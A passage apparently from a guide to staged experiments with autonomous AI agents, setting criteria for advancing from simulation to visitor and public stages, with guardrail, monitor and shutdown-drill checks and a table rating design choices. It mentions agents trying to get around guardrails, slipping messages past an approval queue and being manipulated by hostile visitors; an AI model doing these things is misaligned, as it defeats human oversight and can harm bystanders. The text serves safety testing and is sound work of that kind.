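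The operator should move on once three conditions hold:

- Fewer than 15 kinds have appeared in only one of the 60 runs. The next run would then add less than a quarter of a new kind, and since each run costs about $410, each new kind would cost more than $1,600.
- No agent has tried to get around a guardrail that protects outsiders in any of the 60 runs. If one does, the operator fixes the weakness and restarts the count, and the reserve can pay for one full repeat.
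- The monitor catches at least nine out of ten invented cases that the operator has planted in the logs.

After sixty runs without an attempt, the rate could still be as high as 5% per run, which would mean a 10% chance of an attempt in the two public runs. The guardrails therefore have to stay in place.

**Consenting visitors.** Small groups of visitors, some friendly and some hostile, now try to influence the agent, which can send messages only to people who have enrolled. The operator should decide whether to move on by checking that the guardrails held each time a visitor attacked them, and that staff could stop every agent within minutes in an unannounced drill. A count of clean runs is not enough, because eight of them are still consistent with a problem rate of up to 31%. If a serious new behavior appears, the operator can return to the simulation and replay it with many fresh copies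 of the agent.

**Limited public contact.** The agent can now write to strangers, but a person approves each first message and software caps the total. These runs last longer so the operator can see slow consequences with real people. They should end if a bystander suffers harm, if an agent gets a message past the approval queue, or if reviewers fall more than a week behind on the logs. A team studying only how visitors can manipulate an agent should skip this stage and spend the money on more visitors.

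### Rating the choices

For most teams, the best thing to fund after a simulation is an experiment with hostile visitors on a disposable machine, because the visitors create unexpected situations within days and leave a record of what they were trying to do. The ratings in the table are judgments based on the published experiments, not measurements. The harm column assumes that the operator has no approval queue or limits on contact.

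| Choice | Yield | Interpretability | Cost | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague goals | Medium at first, then repetitive | Low | Low | Medium, because agents guess the limits |
| Little help from the scaffold | Low, mostly clumsy errors | Low | Medium, because agents get stuck | Low |
| Broad permissions | High | Medium | Low on a disposable machine | High if the agent can reach outside systems |
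| Models from several developers | Uncertain | Low without swapped roles | High, because of the repeated runs | Low |
| Hostile visitors | High | High if visitors record their aims | Medium | Medium, because agents may pass on false claims |
| Real money | Medium | Medium, because people often step in | High | Medium, mostly to workers and suppliers |
| Long duration | Low per week, but the best choice for slow failures | Low | High, mostly for reading logs | Medium, and it grows with time |
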